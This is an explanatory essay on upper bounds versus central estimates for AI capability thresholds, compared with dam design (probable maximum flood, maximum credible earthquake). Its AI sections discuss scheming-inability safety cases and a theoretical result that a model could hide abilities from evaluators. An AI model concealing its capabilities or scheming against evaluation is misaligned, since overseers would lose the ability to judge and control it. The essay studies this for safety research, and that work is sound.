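# Upper Bounds and Central Estimates of AI Capability for Safety Margins

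## Central estimates, upper bounds and safety margins

A safety margin is the difference between an estimated load and the limit that a structure or system can tolerate. Engineers leave one because loads vary and because estimates of load and strength are never exact. An aircraft designer, for instance, takes the limit load, which is the largest load the aircraft is expected to meet in service, and multiplies it by a factor of safety to get the ultimate load, which the structure has to survive. If the designer applied the same factor to the load of an average flight instead, they would not know how often a bad gust would use up the margin.

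In AI safety, the load is a model's capability, for example how well it can find exploitable flaws in software or help a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The limit is the level of capability at which serious harm becomes possible. Nobody knows exactly where that level lies, so developers set a capability threshold as a stand-in. METR, a research non-profit, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which describes capability thresholds as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations.

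A developer who wants to stay a safe distance below a threshold needs an upper bound, which is a level that the model's ability will not exceed. The bound can be absolute, as dam engineers have traditionally wanted, or it can hold with a stated probability under stated conditions. Many of the numbers in AI research are instead central estimates, such as a mean score, a median forecast or a trend line through past models. A central estimate is useful for knowing what to expect, but half of all outcomes lie above a median, and the median doesn't show how far above it they could be.

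### Intervals, quantiles and coverage

In a hypothetical example, ten models trained in much the same way have been tested for hacking ability. Their scores average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the developer's capability threshold is 70. An eleventh model of the same kind is about to be tested.

A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an average. For a 95% interval, the developer takes the mean plus or minus $2.26 \times 10/\sqrt{10}$, where 2.26 is the standard multiplier for a sample of ten, and gets 42.8 to 57.2. This is well below a threshold of 70, but it is the wrong range to compare with the threshold, because it is for the average of such models and the developer is going to deploy one particular model.

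The range for a new observation is the prediction interval. NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a reference page from the US standards institute, gives it as

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n$ past observations, $t$ is the multiplier (again 2.26) and $m$ is the number of new observations whose mean one wants to predict. With $m=1$ the interval runs from 26.3 to 73.7, and the threshold is now inside it. If $m$ grows without limit, the formula turns back into the confidence interval. The standards organisation ASTM points out that the prediction interval for a single new observation is always wider than the confidence interval for the mean, and more data does not close the gap. With a hundred past models in place of ten, the confidence interval would shrink to roughly 48 to 52, while the prediction interval would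 still run from about 30 to 70. What remains is the real spread among models, which no amount of sampling removes.

Only the upper end matters for a safety margin. An upper quantile is the level below which a stated share of outcomes falls, so 95% of outcomes fall below the 95th percentile. In the example, the next score should stay below 69.2 with 95% probability and below 79.6 with 99% probability. The first limit is just under the threshold, and the second is well above it. Whether the same ten scores leave a margin therefore depends on how high a chance of an exceedance (an outcome above the stated bound) the developer will accept, which statistics cannot determine.

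Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the stated interval, so an interval labeled "95%" should have 95% coverage. One common shortcut produces less. If the developer treats the sample mean and standard deviation as exact and reads the 95th percentile off a normal curve, the upper limit is 66.4 instead of 69.2. Over many repetitions, limits calculated this way would cover only about 92% of new scores, so nearly 8% would exceed the limit rather than the stated 5%. Even the proper formula assumes that the eleventh model comes from the same population as the first ten. If the developer has changed the training method in the meantime, the 95% figure is no longer justified.

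### What the tail does to a margin

The calculation so far also assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve. Two distributions can look much alike in the middle but differ enormously in their tails, where the rare, extreme outcomes lie. The table compares the normal distribution with a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also symmetric and bell-shaped but has heavier tails. For each distribution, it gives the chance of an outcome above a threshold two or three scale units above the central estimate.

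| Threshold above the estimate | Normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 scale units | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| 3 scale units | 0.13% | 2.9% |

Increasing the margin from two units to three reduces the chance of exceedance by a factor of about 17 under the normal curve, but by a factor of 2.4 under the t distribution. To reach 0.13% under the t distribution, the threshold would have to be about nine units above the estimate.

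In the two columns, a scale unit equals one standard deviation for the normal distribution, but the standard deviation of this t distribution is about 1.73 scale units. At two standard deviations from the centre, the tail probabilities are nearly equal (2.3% for the normal, 2.0% for the t). The t distribution has the larger tail probability only further out, with 0.7% against 0.13% at three standard deviations. Heavy tails therefore matter most far from the centre, which is where a cautious developer wants to put the threshold.

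A modest sample is also not enough to determine which column applies. Twenty draws from the t distribution have about a 56% chance of including nothing more than three units above the centre, and twenty comparable frontier models would be a generous sample. Whatever the shape of the distribution, if the eleventh model is one more draw from the same source as the other ten, it has a 1 in 11 chance of beating all of them, but the ten scores alone don't determine by how much.

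### Three claims about what a model cannot do

Even a well-built interval bounds a particular quantity, and in AI it is easy to lose track of which one. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a theory of capability in AI testing, criticises evaluators for treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, "in specific conditions", so the quantity being bounded depends on those conditions.

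An estimate of a model's capability depends mostly on two conditions. The first is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (further training on the task in question). The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out and what a better effort could draw out. The second condition is the model's affordances, which *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines as the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to it. The paper distinguishes between what a system could do given any affordances at all (its absolute capabilities), what it can do right now (contextual capabilities) and what it could do after acquiring whatever affordances are within its reach (reachable capabilities). In the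 paper's example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web it can find a calculator. A test without the browser would find a real limit on the model that doesn't apply to a product with browsing.

When someone writes that a model cannot do X, the sentence may therefore carry any of three claims, and they need very different evidence.

The most modest upper bound is a *tested-conditions bound*, which covers a model only with the prompts, tools, amount of computation and number of attempts used in the test. Ordinary statistics can support it. If a model fails a task in a hundred independent attempts, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that its success rate in that set-up is below about 3% per attempt. But at a rate of 3%, a user who tries a hundred times still has a 95% chance of at least one success. Much testing also does not aim to measure the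 maximum. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) separates average performance, which takes large samples to measure, from the upper end of what AI agents can achieve. For the upper end, it favours a few long, costly runs in which a person can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA or an infrastructure failure.

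A *later-use bound* covers what the same model could do when other people use it, perhaps a year later, with tools and techniques the evaluators did not have. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) noted that a model might use other models, released later, as tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say that bounding the risk of human misuse requires evaluators to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think this is feasible in principle, since evaluators can work with versions of the model that lack safety training and can fine-tune directly for the dangerous skill. The advantage lasts only as long as the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from being published or stolen. Even then, a national intelligence service may be better than the evaluators at drawing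 out the model's capabilities.

A *future-model bound* covers a model that nobody has trained yet, so the evidence has to come from its predecessors. The usual method is to use a scaling law, a formula fitted to existing models that relates a model's loss or score to its size, its data or the computation spent on training. Loss is the average error in predicting text, so an upper bound on capability corresponds to a lower bound on loss. A developer still has to estimate the ability that matters, such as hacking, from the loss. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* recommended scaling analysis on smaller models before training a large one, but noted that some capabilities emerge only at greater scale, which makes the analysis much harder. The other method is to test for a precursor, a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one and so serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart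 object that nothing guarantees this order. Both abilities might have a common cause and appear together.

Later sections sort their cases by these three claims because even careful people easily slip from one to another. Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers. They praised the openness of the work, but could not establish whether "AI model" meant the bare language model or also its tools, long-term memory and surrounding software, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They also found an assumption in the model's published documentation that if a model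 stays under a set alert level, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level. This is a future-model bound based on tests of a present model. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, however, and could not tell whether the argument had played any part in a deployment decision or was only exploratory research.

### Inability arguments

DeepMind's argument was a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A common format breaks a broad claim, such as "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk", into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

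Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, distinguish three ways to argue that a model will not do some harmful thing X. The first is an inability argument, that the system is not capable of X even without safeguards. The second is a control argument, that it is not capable of X given the safeguards in place. The third is a trustworthiness argument, that the system may be capable of X but will consistently behave well. Goemans and colleagues chose the inability argument for their template because it is the simplest and best understood, and because developers at the time largely relied on it, explicitly or implicitly.

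*Safety Cases* (2024) lays out the standard steps of an inability argument. A red team, a group playing the attacker, works out how users or the AI system itself could cause unacceptable outcomes if nothing restricted the system. The team then designs proxy tasks so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The system must fail these tasks even after being fine-tuned to do them. The argument also requires that fine-tuning reliably elicits the relevant abilities, that the system will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it during the deployment window, and that the red team is about as good as real users and the AI at thinking of ways to cause harm.

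A test run by itself establishes only one of these premises, the failure on the proxy tasks, and that gives a tested-conditions bound. The other premises are needed to extend it to a later-use bound. If any of them is false, the conclusion no longer follows, however low the score was.

Upper bounds on capability are harder to establish than lower bounds. An evaluator needs only one success to show that a model can do X, but showing that it cannot means ruling out every prompt, set of tools and attempt within the scope of the claim. A successful test therefore conclusively sets a lower bound, while a failed test may reflect a weak model or a weak test. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds at all under current methods, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been optimal. Other researchers dispute how broadly this conclusion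 applies.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace that tests give only a lower bound on capability, and derives a version of this claim that holds even when evaluators are diligent. The argument characterises agents by which inputs they can tell apart. An agent that draws fine distinctions can ignore some of them and answer as a cruder agent would, but an agent that cannot tell two inputs apart has to give both the same answer, and an evaluator who can tell them apart will notice. Testing therefore exposes a model that is less discerning than its evaluator, but not one that is more discerning and hides it. Mahran infers that a safety case based only on behaviour has to assume that the model is cooperating.

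This result shows what is possible in principle. To conceal its ability, a model must know how its evaluator perceives things and be able to work out the right imitation, and the theory does not address whether a real model could do either. The result also concerns the ability to draw distinctions, which a task may require but which does not guarantee success at the task. Still, a developer defending an inability argument needs the additional premise that the model was trying.

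Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, of which testing is only one step, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". AI developers are poorly placed to copy this approach. As Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, developers discover a model's capabilities after training rather than engineering them line by line. A language model therefore has no equivalent of a bridge's design load, which is set before the bridge carries any traffic, and its developer must infer one from the model's behaviour.

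The estimate of how much ability severe harm requires can also be wrong. DeepMind's argument assumed that an AI system would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The outside reviewers objected, citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. If severe harm takes less ability than the developer assumed, even a valid upper bound on the model's ability can leave no margin.

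Developers may not be able to rely on inability arguments for much longer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected early safety cases to rely on them and later ones to use other arguments, once models cross dangerous thresholds and developers have to argue that the models' abilities will not lead to unacceptable harm. Developers would still need upper bounds, because a control argument claims that the model cannot do X with the safeguards in place, which requires an upper bound on the model's ability to get around them.

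## The probable maximum flood in dam design

Engineers were calculating upper bounds on floods long before anyone tried to bound the capability of an AI model. The United States has about 16,500 high-hazard dams, meaning dams whose failure would probably kill people, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024). More than four in five of these are earth embankments, which are especially prone to fail when water flows over the top. A spillway is meant to prevent this by carrying floodwater past the dam, and its designer has to decide how large a flood it must carry. For most large high-hazard dams in the United States, the answer has been the probable maximum flood. Engineers derive it from probable maximum precipitation (PMP), an estimate of the most rain that could physically fall on the catchment, the land that drains into the reservoir.

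### From the largest known flood to the largest possible storm

Before 1900, dam designers often had little data except high-water marks. Some designed for a multiple of the largest known flood, such as twice its size, according to *History of Development of Present Practices*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1985 review of dam safety. Many engineers assumed that each stream's largest possible flood had already occurred, and floods overtopped and destroyed some of their earth dams.

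As records accumulated, engineers began to pool the flood peaks of whole regions and fit formulas over the largest of them. This was an improvement because a single stream may not yet have had a large flood. But a flood peak depends on the shape and size of the catchment as well as on the storm. After the flood of March 1913 killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states, engineers at the Miami Conservancy District in Ohio instead compiled a catalogue of extreme rainfalls and worked out what each would have done over the Miami River. In the 1930s the US Army Corps of Engineers illustrated the method with a map and wooden pegs. Each peg stood where a storm had struck, its height showed the depth of the rainfall, and strings joined the tops. The height of the strings above a proposed dam's catchment gave the "maximum possible" rainfall there.

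By the end of that decade meteorologists had recognised that the recorded storms might have fallen short of the maximum, because the air could have been moister. They added an upward correction, which completed the method still in use. Around 1950, "probable" replaced "possible" in the name. The National Academies' *Design Flood Estimates*, another chapter of the 1985 review, explains that the new word was chosen because it sounded less absolute. In practice the two terms meant the same thing, and the maximum was still defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible for a given duration, area, place and time of year.

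### From a recorded storm to a spillway

The calculation begins with the catalogue of severe storms. Many of the worst fell where there were no rain gauges, so surveyors afterwards measured the water in containers people had left outside. The world record for rainfall over four and a half hours, 780 mm in July 1942, comes from a mason jar near Smethport, Pennsylvania.

Next, the analyst decides which of these storms could have struck the catchment. Engineers call this transposition, and it lets them use the worst storm from a much larger region when a valley has only 80 years of records. Federal meteorologists judged that the Smethport storm could have occurred anywhere in a zone about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York. They excluded areas east of the Appalachians because such storms supposedly cannot cross the mountains. The 2024 National Academies committee found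 this plausible but saw no compelling scientific argument for it.

The third step, moisture maximization, scales each storm up. The depth of rain $P$ from a storm is roughly

$$P = E\,q\,w\,D$$

where $q$ is the moisture in the air, $w$ is the speed at which the air rises, $D$ is the duration and $E$ is the efficiency with which the storm turns moisture into rain. The meteorologists who devised the method had no measurements of $w$. They assumed that at least one storm in the catalogue had come very near the strongest combination of updraft and efficiency that nature could produce, which left only the moisture to raise:

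$$P_{\max} = P_{\text{observed}} \times \frac{q_{\max}}{q_{\text{observed}}}$$

Analysts measure moisture as precipitable water, the depth of water that would collect if all the vapour in a column of air condensed. Suppose a storm dropped 400 mm of rain from air that held 50 mm of precipitable water, in a region where the maximum is 70 mm. The analyst multiplies the rainfall by 70/50, or 1.4, to get 560 mm. If the analyst then moves the storm to a catchment where the maximum is 63 mm, a second ratio of 63/70 reduces the rainfall to 504 mm. Further factors allow for mountains.

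Several parts of this step are inconsistent with the idea of a maximum. Analysts cap the first ratio at 1.5, so a 400 mm storm with only 40 mm of precipitable water would scale to 600 mm rather than 700. The cap lowers a figure that is supposed to be an upper bound, and although it is reasonable to distrust a large correction, the National Academies found no clear justification for the value of 1.5. The "maximum" moisture is often a 100-year value, which actual moisture should exceed about once a century. The formula also assumes that extra moisture leaves the updraft unchanged, but recent research suggests that it strengthens short storms. For one-hour extremes, rainfall seems to increase by 1.5 to 2 times the percentage increase in moisture. A 40% increase in moisture would then bring 60% to 80% more rain, but the standard procedure allows for only 40%.

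The analyst repeats this for every relevant storm and draws a smooth curve, called the envelope, over the top of the results across durations and areas. The height of the envelope is the PMP, and the smoothing prevents a gap in the catalogue from producing a dip in the estimate.

To convert a rainfall estimate into a flood estimate, engineers arrange the rainfall into a realistic sequence, subtract what soaks into the ground and feed the rest through a model of how water runs off the catchment. They then calculate the change in the reservoir's storage each hour by subtracting outflow from inflow. Suppose the final rainfall estimate is 560 mm for a catchment of 100 square kilometres, and 60 mm soaks in. The remaining 500 mm is 50 million cubic metres. If the reservoir has room for 10 million, the spillway has to pass the other 40 million. Over 24 hours that is an average of about 460 cubic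 metres a second, with a higher peak.

The estimated flood also depends on how full the reservoir is when the storm arrives and how wet the ground already is. The 1985 committee of the National Academies observed that some engineers choose the worst value for every such factor and end up with an excessively improbable flood, while others choose average values. A probable maximum flood can therefore be calculated using several central estimates.

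### Storms above the estimate

Estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) can be several times a city's record rainfall and still be close to what has fallen nearby. In the 1978 charts, the 24-hour PMP for Washington, D.C., is 36 inches over ten square miles, about five times the city's highest one-day rainfall in 114 years of records. The 12-hour PMP is 32.5 inches, only about 20% more than the 27 inches that fell in 12 hours near Tyro, Virginia, less than 125 miles away, in August 1969.

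Some storms have exceeded PMP estimates. In September 1983, a storm at Prescott, Arizona, breached several small dams. Its heaviest six-hour rainfall over 100 square kilometres was 1.14 times the PMP for general storms, which analysts compute separately from the PMP for local thunderstorms. In 2017, Hurricane Harvey approached or exceeded some multi-day estimates in Texas, and the National Academies point out that it could have dropped much more rain on a slightly different path.

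Curves through world rainfall records have been no more reliable as upper bounds. A 1994 report by the Academies showed an apparent upper limit for rainfall anywhere on Earth, $R = 16.4\,D^{0.48}$, where $R$ is rainfall in inches and $D$ is duration in hours. For three days this gives about 3,250 mm. In February 2007 a storm on La Réunion, a mountainous island in the Indian Ocean, exceeded the curve by 500 mm to more than 1,000 mm over three to six days.

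The estimates have also changed considerably even when no storm exceeded them. Between 1947 and 1978, the federal figures for a 24-hour storm over 200 square miles rose by 10% to 30% across about two-thirds of the eastern United States. The 1985 committee expected further, smaller increases. Several later studies for eastern states instead produced estimates 20% to 60% below the federal values, largely because their analysts restricted where a few crucial storms, above all Smethport, could have occurred. The lower figures may well be right, but a "physical maximum" is very uncertain if it can change this much with a judgment about where one 1942 storm could have occurred. The method gives no interval to express that uncertainty.

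### What the 1985 review found

The National Research Council's committee was aware of most of these objections. It held that probable maximum precipitation could not serve as a fixed criterion because estimates of it change as new data arrive. It also held that the chance of a storm exceeding the estimate could not be determined and probably varied from place to place. Rising estimates put owners of existing dams in an awkward position, because a spillway that had met the standard no longer did, even though the dam had not changed.

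Practice was looser still for smaller dams. The National Academies review's inventory, *Summary of Present Practices on Dam Safety Standards*, lists a dozen fractions of PMP used as design criteria, from 0.9 down to 0.1. The committee objected that such fractions allow no direct evaluation of how safe a dam is. When the probability of the full estimate is unknown, the probability of any fraction of it is unknown too.

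An alternative was to design for a flood with a stated probability. British engineers already used a 10,000-year flood, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. The American committee was wary of this approach. The longest U.S. flood records went back about 150 years, and some rivers had produced floods far larger than anyone could have predicted from their earlier records. In the committee's experience, probability-based estimates of very rare floods were even more likely to change with new data than PMP was.

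A third approach weighed the cost of a bigger spillway against the expected damage from failure. It required the same doubtful probabilities and a decision about how to count deaths. The committee concluded that engineers still had most confidence in PMP as the basis for new, large, high-hazard dams, though it would have liked to express the criteria as annual probabilities. The Academies reviewed the question again in 1994 and recommended no immediate widespread change, partly because no alternative was clearly better.

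### What the 2024 study found

Thirty years later the National Academies asked whether rainfall has an upper bound at all. Robert Horton, the leading American hydrologist of the 1920s, thought meteorology could easily show that it does, but he died without a complete theory, and nobody has produced one since. He also expected record rainfalls to cluster just below the limit over time, but they haven't. Statistical fits to rainfall and flood records mostly suggest heavy tails with no upper bound.

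This doesn't prove that rainfall is unbounded. Dan Cooley, a statistician who co-wrote the study, grants in *Expert Panel Recommends Major Update for Key Rainfall Metric* that a limit seems intuitive, since "there is only so much water on the planet". But that kind of limit doesn't help anyone size a spillway, and the committee argued that even a real and relevant bound would be a poor design standard.

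The argument comes from extreme value statistics. Hydrologists take the heaviest rainfall of each year and fit a distribution with a location $\mu$, a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$. The depth with probability $p$ of exceedance in any year is then

$$z_p = \mu - \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[1-\{-\log(1-p)\}^{-\xi}\right]$$

If $\xi$ is negative, the distribution has an upper bound of $\mu - \sigma/\xi$. If $\xi$ is zero or positive, it has no upper bound (at exactly zero, the formula takes its limiting form). The table shows this for an invented site with $\mu = 50$ mm and $\sigma = 15$ mm.

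| Shape $\xi$ | Upper bound | Depth with a one-in-a-million annual chance of exceedance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 125 mm | 120 mm |
| −0.05 | 350 mm | 200 mm |
| −0.01 | 1,550 mm | 244 mm |
| 0 | none | 257 mm |
| 0.10 | none | 497 mm |

At a shape of −0.20, the bound and the one-in-a-million depth are nearly equal, so the bound adds nothing. As the shape rises from −0.05 to −0.01, the bound more than quadruples, while the depth rises by about a fifth. Short records cannot distinguish such shapes reliably, so an engineer who designs for the bound is using a number that hardly any data could determine. The one-in-a-million depth is less sensitive to the shape but still quite uncertain, since it nearly doubles as the shape rises from zero to 0.10.

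The committee therefore proposed keeping the term PMP but redefining it as the depth of rain that, for a given duration, place, area and climate period, has an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year. The climate period matters because warmer air can hold more water, roughly 7% more per degree Celsius, so even a true maximum would change as the climate warms.

The committee left federal and state agencies to decide what probability counts as "extremely low." Rough estimates of the annual chance of exceeding existing PMP values range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. The National Academies calculate that if the chance were 1 in 10,000 for every high-hazard dam in the country, about two dams a year would on average face catastrophic failure, which the public would probably not accept. By the same arithmetic, a chance of 1 in 10 million would mean one failure about every 600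 years. Failures would also come in clusters because a single storm can overwhelm many dams, as in October 2015, when fifty failed in South Carolina.

### A maximum or a stated probability

A maximum has advantages for a regulator. It provides one number and a yes-or-no test, and officials don't have to state how often they would accept a dam failing above a town. It also doesn't require estimating a one-in-a-million event from a century of data. Despite its criticisms, the 2024 committee called moisture maximization a plausible engineering safety factor. The method has worked tolerably well as a way of making spillways large. Its weakness is that the word "maximum" implies to people living downstream that no risk remains.

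Stating the probability of failure makes the remaining risk explicit and lets an agency compare dams. Suppose one dam has a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of failure and 10 people below it, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance and 1,000 people below it. If a failure killed everyone below the dam, the expected deaths would be 0.001 a year at the first dam and 0.01 at the second. An agency that can afford only one repair should therefore repair the second, even though it is less likely to fail. The agency could not work this out if it knew only that both spillways fell short of PMP.

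But the comparison depends on accurate probabilities. At Whittier Narrows Dam in California, engineers put the chance of exceeding PMP at about 1 in 21,000 per year, with an uncertainty range that spans nearly a factor of 1,000. An error of that size at either of the two imaginary dams could reverse their order. The committee proposes simulating the climate many times at a resolution of about a kilometre, until the simulations contain enough rare storms to estimate how often they occur. It expects this to be feasible within a decade. Engineers would then rely on the models to simulate the most violent storms accurately, which is a large assumption, but they can test it against radar records.

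In the two decades before the study appeared, the main federal dam agencies moved towards decisions that weigh the probability of a flood against its consequences, although they still use PMP as a potential upper limit on their flood curves. In 2019 the American Nuclear Society replaced the probable maximum flood in its design standard for nuclear sites with a probabilistic assessment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses PMP in its safety reviews.

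The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and climate agency, is responsible for new national estimates. Under the U.S. Code's *Improving probable maximum precipitation estimates*, it must plan for an update within six years of the Academies' report, or by 2030, and at least every ten years after that. So far the agency has assembled a library of 40 extreme storms from 1996 to 2024, according to NOAA's *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization*, and in December 2025 it drafted a strategy for working with the people who use the estimates. NOAA's *Learning from the past* reports that the estimates in use around the country are decades old. Those for the Carolinas date from 1978, before Hurricanes Floyd, Matthew and Florence.

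## The maximum credible earthquake and the 2011 Tohoku earthquake

Dams also have to survive earthquakes, and engineers use another maximum for them, the maximum credible earthquake. This is the largest earthquake that seems reasonably possible on a known fault, or within a region of similar geology, given what geologists know or presume about the area. The definition is close to the one in *Selecting Seismic Parameters for Large Dams* (2010), guidelines from the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), a worldwide association of dam engineers.

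The maximum credible earthquake is less extreme than it sounds. *Design Earthquake Estimates*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1985 review of American dam safety, explains that engineers have in mind a "reasonable" return period (the average time between events of at least a given size), not an earthquake that nothing will exceed in 100 million years. Another chapter, *Proposed Earthquake Criteria*, puts the return periods of these earthquakes at perhaps 500 to 1,000 years or more in most areas. The review's figure for probable maximum precipitation is 10,000 to 1,000,000 years, so a dam near an active fault is more likely to experience its maximum earthquake than its maximum flood.

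### From a fault to shaking at the dam

Geologists begin by mapping the faults within at least 100 km of the site, and often within 300 km. They count a fault as active if it has moved in the last 11,000 years, and they include some larger faults whose last known movement was earlier. Then they estimate how much of each fault could break at once. Some engineers assume that three-quarters of its length could, so for a fault 133 km long they would assume a largest rupture of about 100 km.

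The next step converts length into magnitude. Wells and Coppersmith (1994) fitted a line to 77 earthquakes and obtained

$$M = 5.08 + 1.16\,\log_{10} L$$

where $L$ is the length of the rupture at the surface in kilometres. For 100 km this gives 5.08 + 2.32, or magnitude 7.4.

This is a central estimate, so about half of all 100 km ruptures should produce a larger earthquake. Since the standard deviation around the line is 0.28, about one in six should exceed magnitude 7.7. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which a whole unit means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 7.7 releases nearly three times the energy of one of 7.4. The estimate also depends on the rule of three-quarters. If the whole 133 km broke, the central estimate would rise to 7.5.

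A second fitted formula, called an attenuation relation, predicts the shaking at the dam from the magnitude and the distance. Engineers usually take the shortest distance between the fault and the dam, which is cautious. They must also choose a percentile of the predicted shaking, because earthquakes of the same magnitude at the same distance shake the ground by very different amounts. ICOLD recommends the 84th percentile for dams whose failure would have high or extreme consequences, the median for low-consequence dams, and something between the two for the rest.

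On a normal curve, the 84th percentile is one standard deviation above the median. So even if the engineers have the magnitude exactly right, about one in six such earthquakes would shake a high-consequence dam harder than its stated maximum. The National Academies committee found that, with all the uncertainties combined, the value one standard deviation up may be almost twice the mean. Suppose the median shaking at a site is 0.3 g (g is the acceleration of gravity) and the 84th percentile is 0.6 g. If the scatter is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, another standard deviation doubles the shaking to 1.2 g, and about 2% of such earthquakes would exceed that.

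In much of the eastern United States, engineers don't know which faults cause the earthquakes, so they divide the country into provinces of similar geology and estimate a maximum earthquake for each. If a dam stands inside a province, the worst case is an earthquake directly beneath it, but the committee considered this so unlikely that assuming it would give unrealistically large estimates. Engineers instead place the earthquake a small fraction of the province's width away, which is a judgment about probability even though the method doesn't produce one.

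### The 10,000-year alternative

The rival method calculates how often shaking of a given strength should occur. For each possible source, the analyst estimates how often earthquakes of each size happen, how far from the dam they are likely to be and how probable it is that they shake the site harder than some level $a$. In simplified form, the annual rate of exceedance is

$$\lambda(a) = \sum_i \nu_i\,P_i(\text{shaking} > a)$$

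where $\nu_i$ is the yearly number of earthquakes on source $i$ and $P_i$ is the chance that one of them exceeds $a$ at the dam.

Suppose a large fault produces a big earthquake every 1,000 years, and 5% of these would shake the dam by more than 0.5 g. A smaller fault produces a moderate earthquake every 100 years, and 0.5% of these would do the same. The combined rate of shaking above 0.5 g is 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.005, or 0.0001 a year, so 0.5 g is the 10,000-year ground motion for this site. In a 2010 position paper in the industry magazine International Water Power & Dam Construction, ICOLD equates this return period with a 1% chance of exceedance in 100 years.

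The procedure based on a maximum earthquake, usually called the deterministic method, would use only the large fault. It would take the 84th percentile of that fault's shaking, which is below 0.5 g because 0.5 g is the 95th percentile. The probabilistic method is stricter in this case. But if the large fault moved only once in 100,000 years, the 10,000-year ground motion would fall, while the deterministic result would stay the same.

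Supporters of the probabilistic method think dam design should account for how often earthquakes occur. Earthquakes of a given magnitude can be five to ten times rarer in the eastern United States than in the west, and designing for the maximum in both regions ignores this difference. According to ICOLD, the method also includes every source, magnitude and distance, and lets engineers design dams at different sites to comparable levels of risk.

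The main argument for the deterministic method is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough. American records cover a few hundred years at most, and the 1985 committee warned that the uncertainty in the estimated shaking grows substantially once the annual chance falls below about 1 in 1,000. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, describe a well-studied stretch of the San Andreas fault where geologists had dated nine intervals between large earthquakes, a long record for the field. The intervals averaged 132 years with a standard deviation of 105, and estimates of the chance of another such earthquake before 2019 ranged from 7% to 51%. They also report that, for St. Louis, replacing one attenuation relation with another raised the estimated hazard by about 80%, while increasing the assumed maximum magnitude from 7 to 8 raised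 it by about 35%.

The 1985 committee preferred the deterministic method where engineers know the faults. It wanted strict earthquake criteria because a dam that fails in an earthquake causes the whole flood instead of adding to damage already under way. *Seismic Loading and Performance Criteria for Design and Evaluation of Dams* (2023), a comparison by the US emergency agency FEMA, shows that practice is still divided. Australian guidelines for the most dangerous dams require the greater of the maximum credible and the 10,000-year ground motions. Canadian guidelines accept either in their traditional approach, and Japanese draft guidelines from 2005 call for the strongest shaking conceivable at the site, with no return period.

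The 1985 committee also proposed the term "safety evaluation earthquake" for the earthquake that engineers use to check a dam's safety. At a high-hazard dam it equals the maximum credible earthquake, but at a dam whose failure would do less harm it can be smaller. ICOLD adopted the term in 2010 in place of "maximum design earthquake" and "design basis earthquake". It gave no reason for the change, and it kept the maximum credible earthquake as one of the two ways to set the level. The new name is arguably more accurate, since it describes a design decision without implying anything about how large an earthquake is possible. Extensive damage is acceptable at this level of shaking, provided that the dam does not release the reservoir uncontrollably.

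ICOLD considers the deterministic method more suitable where earthquakes are fairly frequent and come from well-identified sources, such as near tectonic plate boundaries. The Japan Trench is one such boundary, and Japanese seismologists had studied it closely.

### Magnitude 9 off Tohoku

The Japan Trench is a subduction zone, where the Pacific plate slides under the plate that carries northeastern Japan, the region called Tohoku. A Japanese government committee had divided the trench into segments and assigned a maximum magnitude to each. *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, by the disaster-risk modeling firm AIR Worldwide, reports maxima of 8 to 8.3 in the northern zones and below 7.5 in the two southern ones. *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) puts the official maximum for the area at about 7.7. The committee gave a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi prefecture a 99% chance of happening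 within 30 years.

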